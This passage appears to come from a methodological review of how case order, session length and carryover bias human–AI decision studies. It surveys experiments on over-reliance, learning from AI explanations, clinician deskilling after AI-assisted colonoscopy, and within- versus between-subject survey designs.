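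Order also had a small effect on how well people corrected wrong boxes. In the second session, feedback accuracy on these boxes was 0.68 for people who had seen the worst model first and 0.70 for people who had seen the best model first. The kitchen result went the other way, as people who saw weaknesses early tended to make fewer errors. People may have relied more on a model that seemed to have improved, though Pesenti and colleagues caution that a difference this small could be noise.

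### Why the results differ

Pesenti and colleagues point out that participants in the kitchen study chose which material to inspect. A person with a good first impression could therefore check less, whereas the face studies required a response to every image. This is plausible, but the similar number of searches in the two orders does not directly support it. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, a 2022 extension of the kitchen paper by Nourani, Roy and colleagues, mentions an earlier version of the tool that assigned people specific examples. Tests of that version found no differences in how people understood the model, and the researchers partly blamed the lack of free exploration. The interface and the task also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choice.

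More freedom can even make order matter less. In *When Algorithms Err*, Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023) found that the effect of a large error on reliance depends on whether it occurs early or late. But timing no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how to use the predictions. Controlling how to use a prediction is different from choosing which cases to look at, but the result is a reason to doubt that freedom alone produced the kitchen effect.

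The six-second limit in Pesenti and colleagues' experiments may have left people too little time to act on a general impression of the model. Honeycutt and colleagues reported no such limit and still found no effect on trust, so the limit can't explain both results. But their participants also worked quickly, taking 14 minutes on average for 90 photographs, or about 9 seconds each even if the instructions and questionnaires took no time. In the kitchen study, people spent more than two minutes on each rule.

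The difficulty of checking the AI is a better-supported explanation. People can easily see whether a box surrounds a clearly visible face, so they have little need to rely on the system, whereas checking a rule about pineapples without the tool means watching many videos. Pesenti and colleagues blurred their photographs because they suspected that obvious errors would hide order effects, and order affected agreement with wrong boxes mainly in the difficult images.

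Difficulty may affect ratings in the opposite way. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate when it made errors on easy tasks than when it made them on hard ones. An early mistake on an easy case might therefore lower people's opinion of a system more than an early mistake on a hard case, even though people can easily correct it.

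Whether a study finds an order effect also depends on what it measures. Honeycutt and colleagues measured opinions about the system, so their study does not show whether order changed how well people reviewed the photographs. Pesenti and colleagues measured both ratings and behaviour, and found order effects only in behaviour. But the kitchen study found an effect on people's estimates of accuracy for particular items, so order can affect ratings too. Asking people how well a tool detects carrots may reveal an effect that general statements about trust miss.

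These experiments differ from each other in several ways, so we cannot tell which difference was decisive. Order effects on behaviour seem most likely where checking the AI takes real effort, which is also where people most need an oversight tool.

AI mistakes that participants see before the first real case can affect a study's results. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether an exercise in critically evaluating an AI system's performance would help people rely on it more appropriately. The exercise instead reduced reliance among the 234 participants, possibly because it exposed them to the system's weaknesses early. Practice cases in a tutorial could have a similar effect, so researchers need to control how many errors these contain.

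### How judgments change over a long session

Studies of AI advice often ask each person to make 20 to 50 decisions in a row. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023, LMU Munich and fortiss), Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked whether these long series cause some of the over-reliance that researchers observe. Studies still use the format. For example, participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) made 50 predictions with AI advice.

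Zhang and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. A model suggested an answer, and some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong suggestion. One group completed all ten blocks in a single session, while the other waited at least an hour between blocks.

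In the single-session group without explanations, the fitted share of wrong suggestions that people accepted rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Practice can explain why people got faster, but it should also have made them better at spotting wrong suggestions.

The breaks did not clearly help, as they should have if the length of the session were the cause. Time per biography roughly halved in the group with breaks too, and a regression showed more over-reliance in that group. The regression is weak evidence that the breaks did harm, because it treats each block's result as a separate observation even though the same dozen or so people produced all ten results in a condition. When the researchers compared one overall score per participant, the two groups did not differ significantly. The breaks were also a poor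 remedy for tedium, since participants complained about the number of sessions.

Zhang and colleagues therefore leave open whether people became tired or came to trust the model. Later work makes growing trust more plausible. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to estimate a system's accuracy after each of three rounds, while the true figure stayed at 80%. Estimates rose with every round when 144 people reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, but fell between the first round and the third when 107 people reviewed boxes around faces. The biography task also used text and an 80% accurate model, so the participants in Munich may have come to overestimate the model in the same way.

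Scrutiny also declined in long-term data on professional reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell and the median size of the AI's changes stayed flat, so neither general leniency nor smaller changes is a likely explanation.

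The data do not show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether disagreement with an agent declines over time, as a possible sign that people are giving in to it. But disagreement also declines when the agent improves. The Munich design avoids this problem because every block contains a known error.

People may also check less on purpose. An interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described examining an AI system's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once satisfied with it. A rest break would not change that decision about where to spend effort. With fatigue, attention fails even when the person means to keep checking. One form of this is the vigilance decrement, which *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines as a falling chance of noticing rare but important events as time on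 a task increases. The same paper describes safety devices that require train drivers to press a button regularly, which drivers learned to do automatically even when their alertness had dropped. Clicking "approve" may be equally poor evidence that a reviewer is paying attention.

None of these studies of people reviewing AI output measured tiredness separately from trust. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), a technical paper on dividing cases between an AI and a human expert, assumes a pattern of tiredness by simulating an expert who warms up and then tires along a curve based on earlier psychology research.

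Session length matters more in within-subject studies, because they usually ask each person for more decisions. If everyone judges 25 biographies with explanations and 25 without, the second condition comes when people are spending the least time on each case. Counterbalancing removes this bias from the average only if scrutiny declines equally in both conditions. In the Munich group with breaks, over-reliance rose over time with explanations and fell slightly without them, though the groups were too small for that difference to be strong evidence.

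### Random and fixed case orders

Researchers have to choose an order for the cases even in a between-subject study. Suppose explanations in the loan study raise accuracy by 8 points when the model's mistakes come early and by 2 points when they come late. If everyone sees the mistakes early, the study will find an effect of about 8 points. The comparison is fair, because the explanation and control groups see the same sequence, but the result holds only for that sequence.

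If each person gets a separate random order, the mistakes come early for some people and late for others in both groups. The comparison then estimates the average effect over the possible orders, which would be 5 points if early and late mistakes were equally common. Random case order does not remove carryover between conditions in a within-subject study.

A fixed order does not distort the comparison if it affects both groups equally. In the kitchen study, Nourani and colleagues found no sign that the order of the rules changed the effect of explanations on errors, but it did change their effect on confidence. In a simulatability test after the main task, people predicted whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. They were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, when guessing would give 50%. Among people who had started with the tool's weaknesses,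 explanations made them significantly more confident in these predictions. Among those who had started with its strengths, the difference was not significant. A study using only one of the two orders could therefore have reached either conclusion about whether explanations produce unjustified confidence, depending on which it used.

Some experiments about order have the same limitation. Pesenti and colleagues shuffled the images once for each condition and showed everyone in that condition the same sequence. Their first experiment had 359 participants but only three sequences, so some of the small differences between conditions could come from where particular images fell in the sequence.

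Honeycutt and colleagues checked whether the order of the passages could explain their own result. The 144 people whose estimates of accuracy rose had all seen the textbook passages in the same order. The researchers repeated the study with 94 students and used every possible order of the three sets of passages equally often. Estimates still rose between the first round and the third, so the original order had not created the whole effect. But the round now accounted for 4.5% of the variation in estimates, compared with 16.6% before. The fixed order may have exaggerated the trend, or the students may have reacted differently from the original crowdworkers.

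In small studies, full randomisation may by chance show one group more of the model's mistakes early. Zhang and colleagues limited this risk by shuffling the ten blocks, and the biographies within each block, while keeping one wrong suggestion in every block. Each participant got a different order, but nobody could see more than two wrong suggestions in a row.

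## Experiments on what people keep after the AI's help is taken away

Researchers can measure a tool's lasting effects by taking away the AI or its explanations and testing people again, ideally alongside a group that never had them. When people retain a useful lesson, as in the loan study, a counterbalanced comparison understates the tool's benefit. Lasting false beliefs or bad habits make the tool's benefits look larger and any harm it does look smaller.

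### What explanations taught investors and property experts

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, 607 online participants played an investment game. They saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and decided whether to invest 10 units of money. They doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise.

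Everyone first made decisions about 10 borrowers without help. They then made 20 decisions with an AI system's prediction of whether each borrower would repay. For one group, coloured bars also showed how much each trait had contributed to the prediction. Finally, everyone judged the first 10 borrowers again without help. Nobody learned during the game whether their decisions were right.

The explanations changed how people weighed the traits, and much of the change lasted. In the model, competitiveness strongly lowered the predicted chance of repayment and patience strongly raised it. By the final stage, the explanations had raised the weight people gave to competitiveness by 149% and to patience by 59%, compared with the start. Predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on the weights.

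People did not keep everything they learned from the explanations. At the start they relied most on agreeableness, which had little effect on the model's predictions. They gave it 45% less weight while the explanations were visible, but went back to their old view once the explanations were gone.

The lessons that people kept made their decisions worse:

| Share of decisions that were correct | Alone | With the AI | Alone again |
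|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Much of the damage involved the most competitive borrowers, whom people already distrusted too much. The explanations reinforced this distrust. In the final stage, people who had seen explanations invested in 45% of these borrowers, compared with 55% in the other group.

These figures give a rough estimate of how carryover differs between predictions with and without explanations. Between the first and last stages, accuracy rose by 2.4 points in the predictions-only group and fell by 4.2 points in the explanation group, a gap of 6.6 points. In a counterbalanced study, half of that gap, 3.3 points, would be added to the estimated effect of the explanations. The explanations lowered accuracy by 5.6 points while people could see them, so the pooled estimate would show a loss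 of only 2.3 points.

This calculation assumes that people would carry over as much into a period with predictions as they did into one without any help. The experiment also had no group that worked alone throughout, so it can't measure the gap between AI help and no help.

The second experiment included such a group. Bauer and colleagues asked 153 German property experts how much certain features of a flat, including the share of Green voters in its district, add to its price per square metre. The experts then estimated the prices of eight flats in Frankfurt or Cologne, either alone, with AI predictions, or with predictions and explanations. Afterwards they stated their beliefs about the features again, without help.

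Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs about what each feature was worth by an average of €299, compared with €166 for those who worked alone and €165 for those who saw only predictions. Explanations had about 50% more influence when they pointed in the same direction as the expert's earlier belief. What people carry over therefore depends partly on their earlier beliefs, so a gap measured in one group may not apply to another.

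The experts also applied their new beliefs to a different market. Their last task was to price a flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany, without help. For a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations gave an average of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €4,752 among those who had worked alone. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €5,231. Each average is based on few people, and the difference for districts with many Green voters was significant only at the 10% level. Still, the result suggests that using different material in each period, even material from a different city, may not prevent carryover.

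A counterbalanced version of this experiment would understate how much explanations change people's price estimates, because the changed beliefs would also affect estimates in the control period. Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference in the accuracy of the estimates, so the experiment doesn't show which way a comparison of accuracy would be biased.

### Repeating an AI's mistakes without the AI

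People can also pick up an AI's errors from its answers alone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed people images of simulated tissue with dark and light cells. Participants decided whether each sample showed an invented disease, based on which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer for every mixture except 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always misjudged.

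In one experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it, while another 99 people worked alone throughout. On the mixture that the AI always misjudged, the first group made errors 35% of the time with the AI and 18% of the time after it was taken away. The group that worked alone made errors 6% and 5% of the time in the same two phases.

The second group never switched, so comparing the two groups in the second phase gives a direct estimate of the carryover gap. Earlier use of the AI raised the error rate in that phase by 13 percentage points.

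Vicente and Matute then ran a counterbalanced experiment with 197 people. The error rates on the same mixture were:

| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone first | Alone: 7% | AI: 37% |
| AI first | AI: 37% | Alone: 33% |
| AI minus alone | +30 points | +4 points |

The AI added an estimated 30 points to the error rate in the first period. The pooled estimate is 17 points, so a researcher who reported it alone would miss almost half of the harm.

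Practice or fatigue probably doesn't explain why the two phases differ, because people who worked alone throughout the earlier experiment hardly changed between phases. Here, the error rate for working alone was 7% in the first phase and 33% in the second. The gap seems to come almost entirely from the AI condition. The researchers had expected that working alone first would protect people from the AI's bad advice, but the error rate with the AI was 37% in either order.

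Many participants extended the AI's error to new cases even though the screen showed when the AI was switched off and 81% said they had noticed mistakes in its advice. When the two colours were equally common, people who had already used the AI chose the answer its bias favoured in 3.7 of 5 cases, compared with 2.7 among those who had not.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later paper on the same problem, reports that such warnings reduce how much of an AI's bias people absorb. It also describes a group of clinicians who changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently because they had guessed its criteria. In the investment game, by contrast, unexplained predictions had no significant lasting effect on how people weighed the traits. The results may differ because an error tied to a single visible pattern is easier to absorb than a rule involving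 ten traits. When the pattern is simple, a control condition that shows predictions without explanations may have its own carryover effect.

A biased AI can affect the answers people give before they see its advice. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or happy. They made 150 judgments alone. In the next 300, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Interacting with the AI made their initial answers more biased.

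Many studies treat the answer people give before seeing the AI's advice as a measure of what they would do without the AI. After the first few cases, that answer may already reflect advice on earlier cases. If that advice was biased, the supposedly unaided answers get worse, and the comparison favours the AI.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied 160 people who made decisions with AI advice and explanations. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people inferred flawed strategies from it and did worse at the task once the AI's help ended. Incorrect explanations also made people do worse while they were working with the AI. A counterbalanced comparison with a control condition would understate the harm, because people who started with the incorrect explanations would carry the flawed strategies into the control period. Researchers could miss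 this risk if they check only whether the AI's answers are correct.

### When explanations teach something useful

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found useful learning with one format of help and none with two others. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first question tested what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

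The researchers compared three kinds of AI help with a baseline in which people learned only whether their answer was right. They measured improvement over the first question as a share of the improvement possible. Someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. Subtracting the baseline's average score from the score with each kind of help gives these differences:

| What the AI provided | Benefit while people had the help | Benefit on the later question |
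|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with explanation | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, after people gave their own answer | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Explanation without recommendation | 0.26 | 0.20 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate decisions. Only the explanation without a recommendation had a significant effect on the later question, and a repeat of that experiment confirmed it. The two null results came from experiments with 251 and 268 people, which Gajos and Mamykina had designed to detect differences as small as a fifth of a standard deviation.

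The explanations were good enough to teach the facts, since people in all three experiments learned from them when they answered alone and then read the explanation as feedback. Gajos and Mamykina think that a recommendation lets people act without engaging with the explanation, whereas people who get only the explanation have to work out what it implies.

A counterbalanced study that used the same facts in both periods would therefore underestimate the benefit of the explanation without a recommendation, the only one of the three formats that teaches people anything. Its carryover gap of −0.20 would reduce the pooled estimate from 0.26 to 0.16, a loss of nearly 40%. The estimates for the other two formats would hardly change, so the study could favour them.

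Gajos and Mamykina avoided most of this problem in their within-subject experiments by assigning different facts to different conditions, because learning about avocados helps little with a question about soy beans. This method works less well when people learn about the AI's general weaknesses or about a feature that matters in every case.

Unlike in the nutrition experiments, explanations shown beside predictions had a lasting effect in the investment game. The investors saw bars for the same ten traits 20 times, while people in the nutrition experiments saw the AI's explanation of each fact only once. Repetition may produce carryover even when people pay little attention to any single explanation. The simulated nutrition AI was also always right. The nutrition experiments tested learning only within a session that typically lasted six minutes, so they don't show how long the benefit would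 have lasted.

People can also learn when an AI provides both recommendations and explanations. Gajos and Mamykina cite an earlier study in which people learned from an AI that recommended chess moves and gave carefully written reasons for them. They doubt that this generalises, because people who play chess are usually already absorbed in the game.

Feedback may determine whether people take away something useful or harmful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses earlier experiments to see when people working with an AI do better than either could alone. Explanations were associated with better joint results when people also received feedback, and with worse results when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that feedback was the cause. But it fits the investment game, in which people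 couldn't discover that they were giving competitiveness too much weight. Feedback could therefore change the direction of the bias, because people who can test what an explanation suggests are more likely to bring a useful lesson into the control period.

### Working without the AI after weeks or months

Most of these experiments took place in a single session, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study. In each session, participants judged whether information was true, first alone, then with a chatbot's help, and then alone again. They were more accurate with the chatbot's help, but their accuracy on new items they judged alone afterwards declined from week to week.

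If the chatbot caused this decline, a counterbalanced comparison would exaggerate its benefit, because people who had used it would do worse in the control condition. But participants may also have lost interest over the four weeks. To calculate a carryover gap, researchers would need to compare them with people who judged the same items over the same period without the chatbot.

Two versions of an AI can also leave people with different habits. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), people marked faces in videos with help from one of two systems. The zealous AI suggested almost anything that might be a face, while the restrained AI made fewer false suggestions but missed more faces. The researchers warn that working with a poorly suited AI could erode people's skills, and suggest that the zealous AI may have raised people's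 standards by showing them how much there was to mark. If so, a counterbalanced comparison would understate the zealous AI's advantage, because people who used it first would remain more thorough after switching to the restrained one.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence from professional practice comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using an AI system to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

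Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

After the AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether it was on, so the same doctors alternated between working with and without it. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using the AI, 2.9 percentage points more than without it in the same three months. This suggests that the AI raised detection, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Detection with the AI was still 3.1 points lower than before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials may likewise come from doctors performing worse in the control condition.

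That conclusion depends on what caused the drop. If using the AI made doctors less attentive on the days without it, the 2.9-point difference is inflated. But if something else lowered detection on all days, the comparison within the later period is fair and the earlier 28.4% is irrelevant.

The drop in detection may have had other causes. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The increase came mainly from the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take other patients from their waiting lists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds two more possible causes, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of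 patients. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that changed. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when an AI reliably handles one part. These explanations matter for training doctors but make little difference to the bias, because detection in the control condition falls whether doctors have lost a skill or stopped using it.

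To calculate a carryover gap, researchers would need detection rates over the same months from similar doctors who never used the AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no such group, and in their reply to critics they described their study as a source of hypotheses.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting change in either direction. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors before they used an AI system, while they used it and after its removal. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

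| | Before | With the AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their raw detection rate was still higher after its removal than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Some doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. Taken at face value, these results imply little bias in a counterbalanced comparison, but this trial also had no group that never used the AI. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, so what they learned from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

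The two colonoscopy studies are less contradictory than they appear. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. This overlaps with the Polish interval, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of attention might fade once doctors stop using the AI entirely. If so, a trial that alternates days with and without the AI would be more biased in the AI's favour than one in which each doctor switches once and has time to readjust.

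## Studies that put the same question to both designs

The most direct way to test whether a within-subject design changes a result is to ask the same question both within and between subjects. Researchers can run one study of each kind, randomly assign people to one design or the other, or compare the first period of a counterbalanced study with the second. Once people have seen both conditions, the difference between the conditions shrinks if people still use what they learned from the tool or try to give consistent answers, and grows if they judge each condition against the other.

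### One explanation style or four

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested whether the style of an explanation affects how fair an automated decision seems. Participants read about fictional people whom a computer system had turned down, such as Sarah, a driver who did not qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The explanations came in four styles:

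- how strongly each factor had counted for or against the person
- how much each factor would have to change to alter the decision
- a similar past case (for Sarah, a customer named Claire who went on to have an accident)
- statistics on people of the same age, gender, income or occupation

Participants then used five-point scales to rate whether they understood the decision process, whether the factors were appropriate, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

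The between-subject study split 325 people into five groups of 65. Four groups each saw a single explanation style across 12 cases, and the fifth saw no explanations. The style made no significant difference to ratings, except for the fairness of the process in loan cases and the appropriateness of the factors.

The within-subject study had 65 participants and used only loan and insurance cases. In each case, four companies had rejected the same person, and each company explained its decision in a different style. The styles appeared in random order. This time, style significantly affected ratings of fairness and appropriateness in both loan and insurance cases. In loan cases, it also significantly affected ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome. Explanations that cited similar past cases were generally rated worst, especially compared with explanations of what would have to change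 for a different decision.

The precision that within-subject comparisons usually add does not explain the new differences. The degrees of freedom that Binns and colleagues report indicate that their test treated each person's four ratings as if they came from four different people, so it gained no precision from comparing people with themselves.

The test statistics also show that the two studies' results differ less than their lists of significant results suggest. Style accounted for about 3% of the variation in fairness ratings for loans when people saw one style, and about 8% when they saw all four. For appropriateness, it accounted for about 6% when people saw one style, and 4% (loans) and 7% (insurance) when they saw four. Seeing several styles seems to have strengthened the effect of style on fairness ratings, but appropriateness ratings differed between styles even when each person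 saw only one.

Carryover of information is an unlikely cause of the larger differences. Suppose one company tells a rejected applicant that £2,000 more income would have changed the decision. A participant who then reads another company's explanation, about a similar past borrower, still knows about the £2,000. Carrying information forward in this way should make participants' ratings of the four explanations more alike. The ratings moved apart, which fits a contrast effect. A similar past case may seem an adequate reason until the participant has seen an explanation that tells the applicant what to change.

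Binns and colleagues suggest a slightly different account, in which people who see the same style repeatedly get used to it and pay more attention to the cases. Each participant in the between-subject study saw a single style, with a new applicant every time. In the within-subject study, the style changed but the applicant didn't, so participants had little besides the style to base different ratings on. A between-subject study with only one case per person would help to separate the two accounts, because habituation would be the better explanation if style mattered there, and contrast would be the better one if style still made no difference.

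The studies also used different scenarios. The between-subject study added promotions at work and frozen bank accounts, and nobody in it read about four companies rejecting the same person. A cleaner comparison would use only the first explanation each person in the within-subject study rated, when they had nothing to compare it with. But with 65 people and four styles, that leaves about 16 per style, far too few to detect differences of this size.

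Which study better predicts people's reactions depends on how many explanations they see. Most people who receive an automated decision see one, so the between-subject result is a better guide to their reactions than ratings from people who compared four styles. Binns and colleagues point out that someone applying to several lenders may see several explanations, and that person's reactions may be closer to the within-subject result.

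### Understanding and trust in each half of a session

Binns and colleagues changed several things at once, so a comparison within one experiment is more informative. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) provides one. In this study, 128 people saw seven charts and images of the kind that explanation methods produce, such as a heatmap marking a suspected defect on a circuit board. Each person saw all seven both with and without a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the participants started with the written explanations and half without. After each item, participants rated on a five-point scale how well they understood the model being explained and how far they trusted its prediction.

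In the full data, the written explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26, and both effects were highly significant. Truss and colleagues had also planned in advance to analyse the first half of the session alone. The overall averages and those for the first half together imply the averages for the second half:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived understanding** | | |
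| Without written explanation | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| With written explanation | 3.91 | 4.01 |
| Difference | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| **Trust** | | |
| Without written explanation | 3.83 | 3.69 |
| With written explanation | 3.92 | 4.10 |
| Difference | +0.09 | +0.41 |

The effect on understanding was the same in both halves. The effect on trust was small and not significant in the first half (p = 0.40) but more than four times as large in the second.

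#### Lost precision or a contrast effect?

The estimate for trust fell from 0.256 in the main analysis to 0.095 in the first-half analysis and was no longer significant. Truss and colleagues attribute the loss of significance to lower precision, not to a changed estimate. The first-half analysis uses half the data and compares different people, so its standard error is 0.112, about three times that of the main analysis. But an estimate of 0.256 would still have been 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level.

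Average trust follows the pattern of a contrast effect. People trusted the bare charts less if they had already seen the written explanations (3.69) than if they started with the bare charts (3.83). People trusted the explained versions more if they had already seen the bare charts (4.10) than if they started with the explained versions (3.92). The difference between the two halves gives a carryover gap of about +0.32, which would mean the pooled estimate is 0.16 too high.

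Chance could also have produced this gap. Its standard error is about 0.19, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.69. Among the 75 people who passed all the attention and honesty checks, the first-half effect on trust was 0.281 (p = 0.055), almost identical to the 0.278 for both halves together. This counts against contrast, because attentive people should be at least as likely as others to compare the two versions. The low first-half estimate in the full sample comes from the 53 people who failed at least one check, and careless answers may have produced it.

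The *t* statistic for trust is 4.37, so by the sensitivity calculation described earlier, a gap of about 0.28 would make the pooled result non-significant. The study's own estimate of the gap is slightly above that. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for an effect on trust depends on comparisons within people and that the comparison between people does not independently confirm it. For perceived understanding, the gap would have to be about 0.44, and the study's estimate is close to zero.

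#### The order effect on understanding

Truss and colleagues also found that order significantly changed the effect of written explanations on self-rated understanding. People who started without the explanations rated their understanding 0.455 points higher with them, while the difference was 0.247 for people who started with them. The researchers interpret this as a learning effect, in which people gain more from an explanation after trying to interpret the chart alone.

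A simpler explanation fits the same figures. Ratings of understanding were about 0.10 points higher in the second half in both conditions, which is enough to make a constant effect of 0.35 appear as about 0.45 in one order and 0.25 in the other. Counterbalancing removes a rise like this, as it did the practice effect in the loan example, so a difference between the two orders is poor evidence that the pooled estimate is biased. The relevant comparison is between the effects in the two periods, which are almost identical here.

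The agreement is somewhat surprising, because the second half repeated the same seven charts without a break. People who started with the written explanations had read about each chart shortly before seeing it again without an explanation. If they had remembered what they read, they should have understood the unexplained charts unusually well, and the second-half difference should have been smaller.

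One possible reason is that many people read little of the text. The explanation of the circuit board heatmap is about 200 words long, but the median participant spent only 14.8 seconds on the page, including time to answer the questions. Another is that what participants remembered from the explanations raised their ratings of the bare charts, while comparison with the fuller version lowered them by the same amount. The data cannot rule this out. The estimate of the gap for understanding has a standard error of about 0.20, so the gap could be as large as the effect itself.

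Truss and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood the model but did not test that understanding. Someone may give a low rating because the screen shows little information, yet remember enough from the earlier explanation to predict what the model will do. A simulatability test on the same charts could therefore show carryover that does not appear in the ratings.

### Survey experiments that randomly assigned the design

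Political scientists have tested the two designs on a much larger scale. Most of their survey experiments are "post-only", meaning that each person sees one version of a question or message and then gives an opinion. In a repeated-measures design, each person gives an opinion twice, either before and after a message or in response to two versions of the same question (a within-subject design).

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared these designs across six studies. Repeated measures tended to give the same results as the standard design, with much greater precision. The researchers encouraged others to adopt them, and many did. But only one of the six studies, the "welfare" experiment described earlier, used a within-subject design. About half of its 900 participants answered both versions of the question.

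*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a larger test with 13,163 American adults. Each person took part in six short experiments, and the researchers randomly chose two of them to be post-only and four to use repeated measures. In each experiment, the people in the two designs therefore differed only by chance and answered the same questions.

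Three of the experiments were within-subject. One repeated the welfare question, one asked about affirmative action for women or for racial minorities, and one asked about opening a methadone clinic two miles or a quarter of a mile from the respondent's home. The table shows how much larger or smaller the estimated effect was in the within-subject version than in the post-only version. AmeriSpeak recruits a random sample of the population, while people volunteer to join Prolific and Lucid.

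| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare or assistance to the poor | −21% | −33% | −20% |
| Affirmative action for women or minorities | −17% | −43% | −15% |
| Distance of the clinic | −11% | +77% | +8% |

Across six experiments and three samples, the repeated-measures estimate was smaller in 16 of 18 comparisons. Six of the 18 differences were significant, including five reductions and the large increase for the clinic on Prolific. The later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* (2026), also reports a consistent reduction, which Liu and Zhang put at roughly 20% on average.

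Pressure to be consistent could explain the results for welfare and affirmative action. Someone who has just supported more assistance to the poor may feel awkward about opposing more welfare, and someone who first opposed welfare may then express less support for assistance to the poor. Either way, the second answer moves towards the first and the estimated effect shrinks.

The clinic question may work differently. A quarter of a mile is hard to judge on its own, much as people in Birnbaum's experiment had trouble rating the size of a single number. Seeing both distances could make the nearer clinic seem especially near. This is speculative, because the increase was large only on Prolific.

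McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, tested whether repeated questions produce smaller effects because people stick to their first opinion, or larger ones because people get a chance to revise it. Their two survey experiments favoured the second possibility. Within-subject designs therefore do not always shrink effects, even when the outcome is a political opinion.

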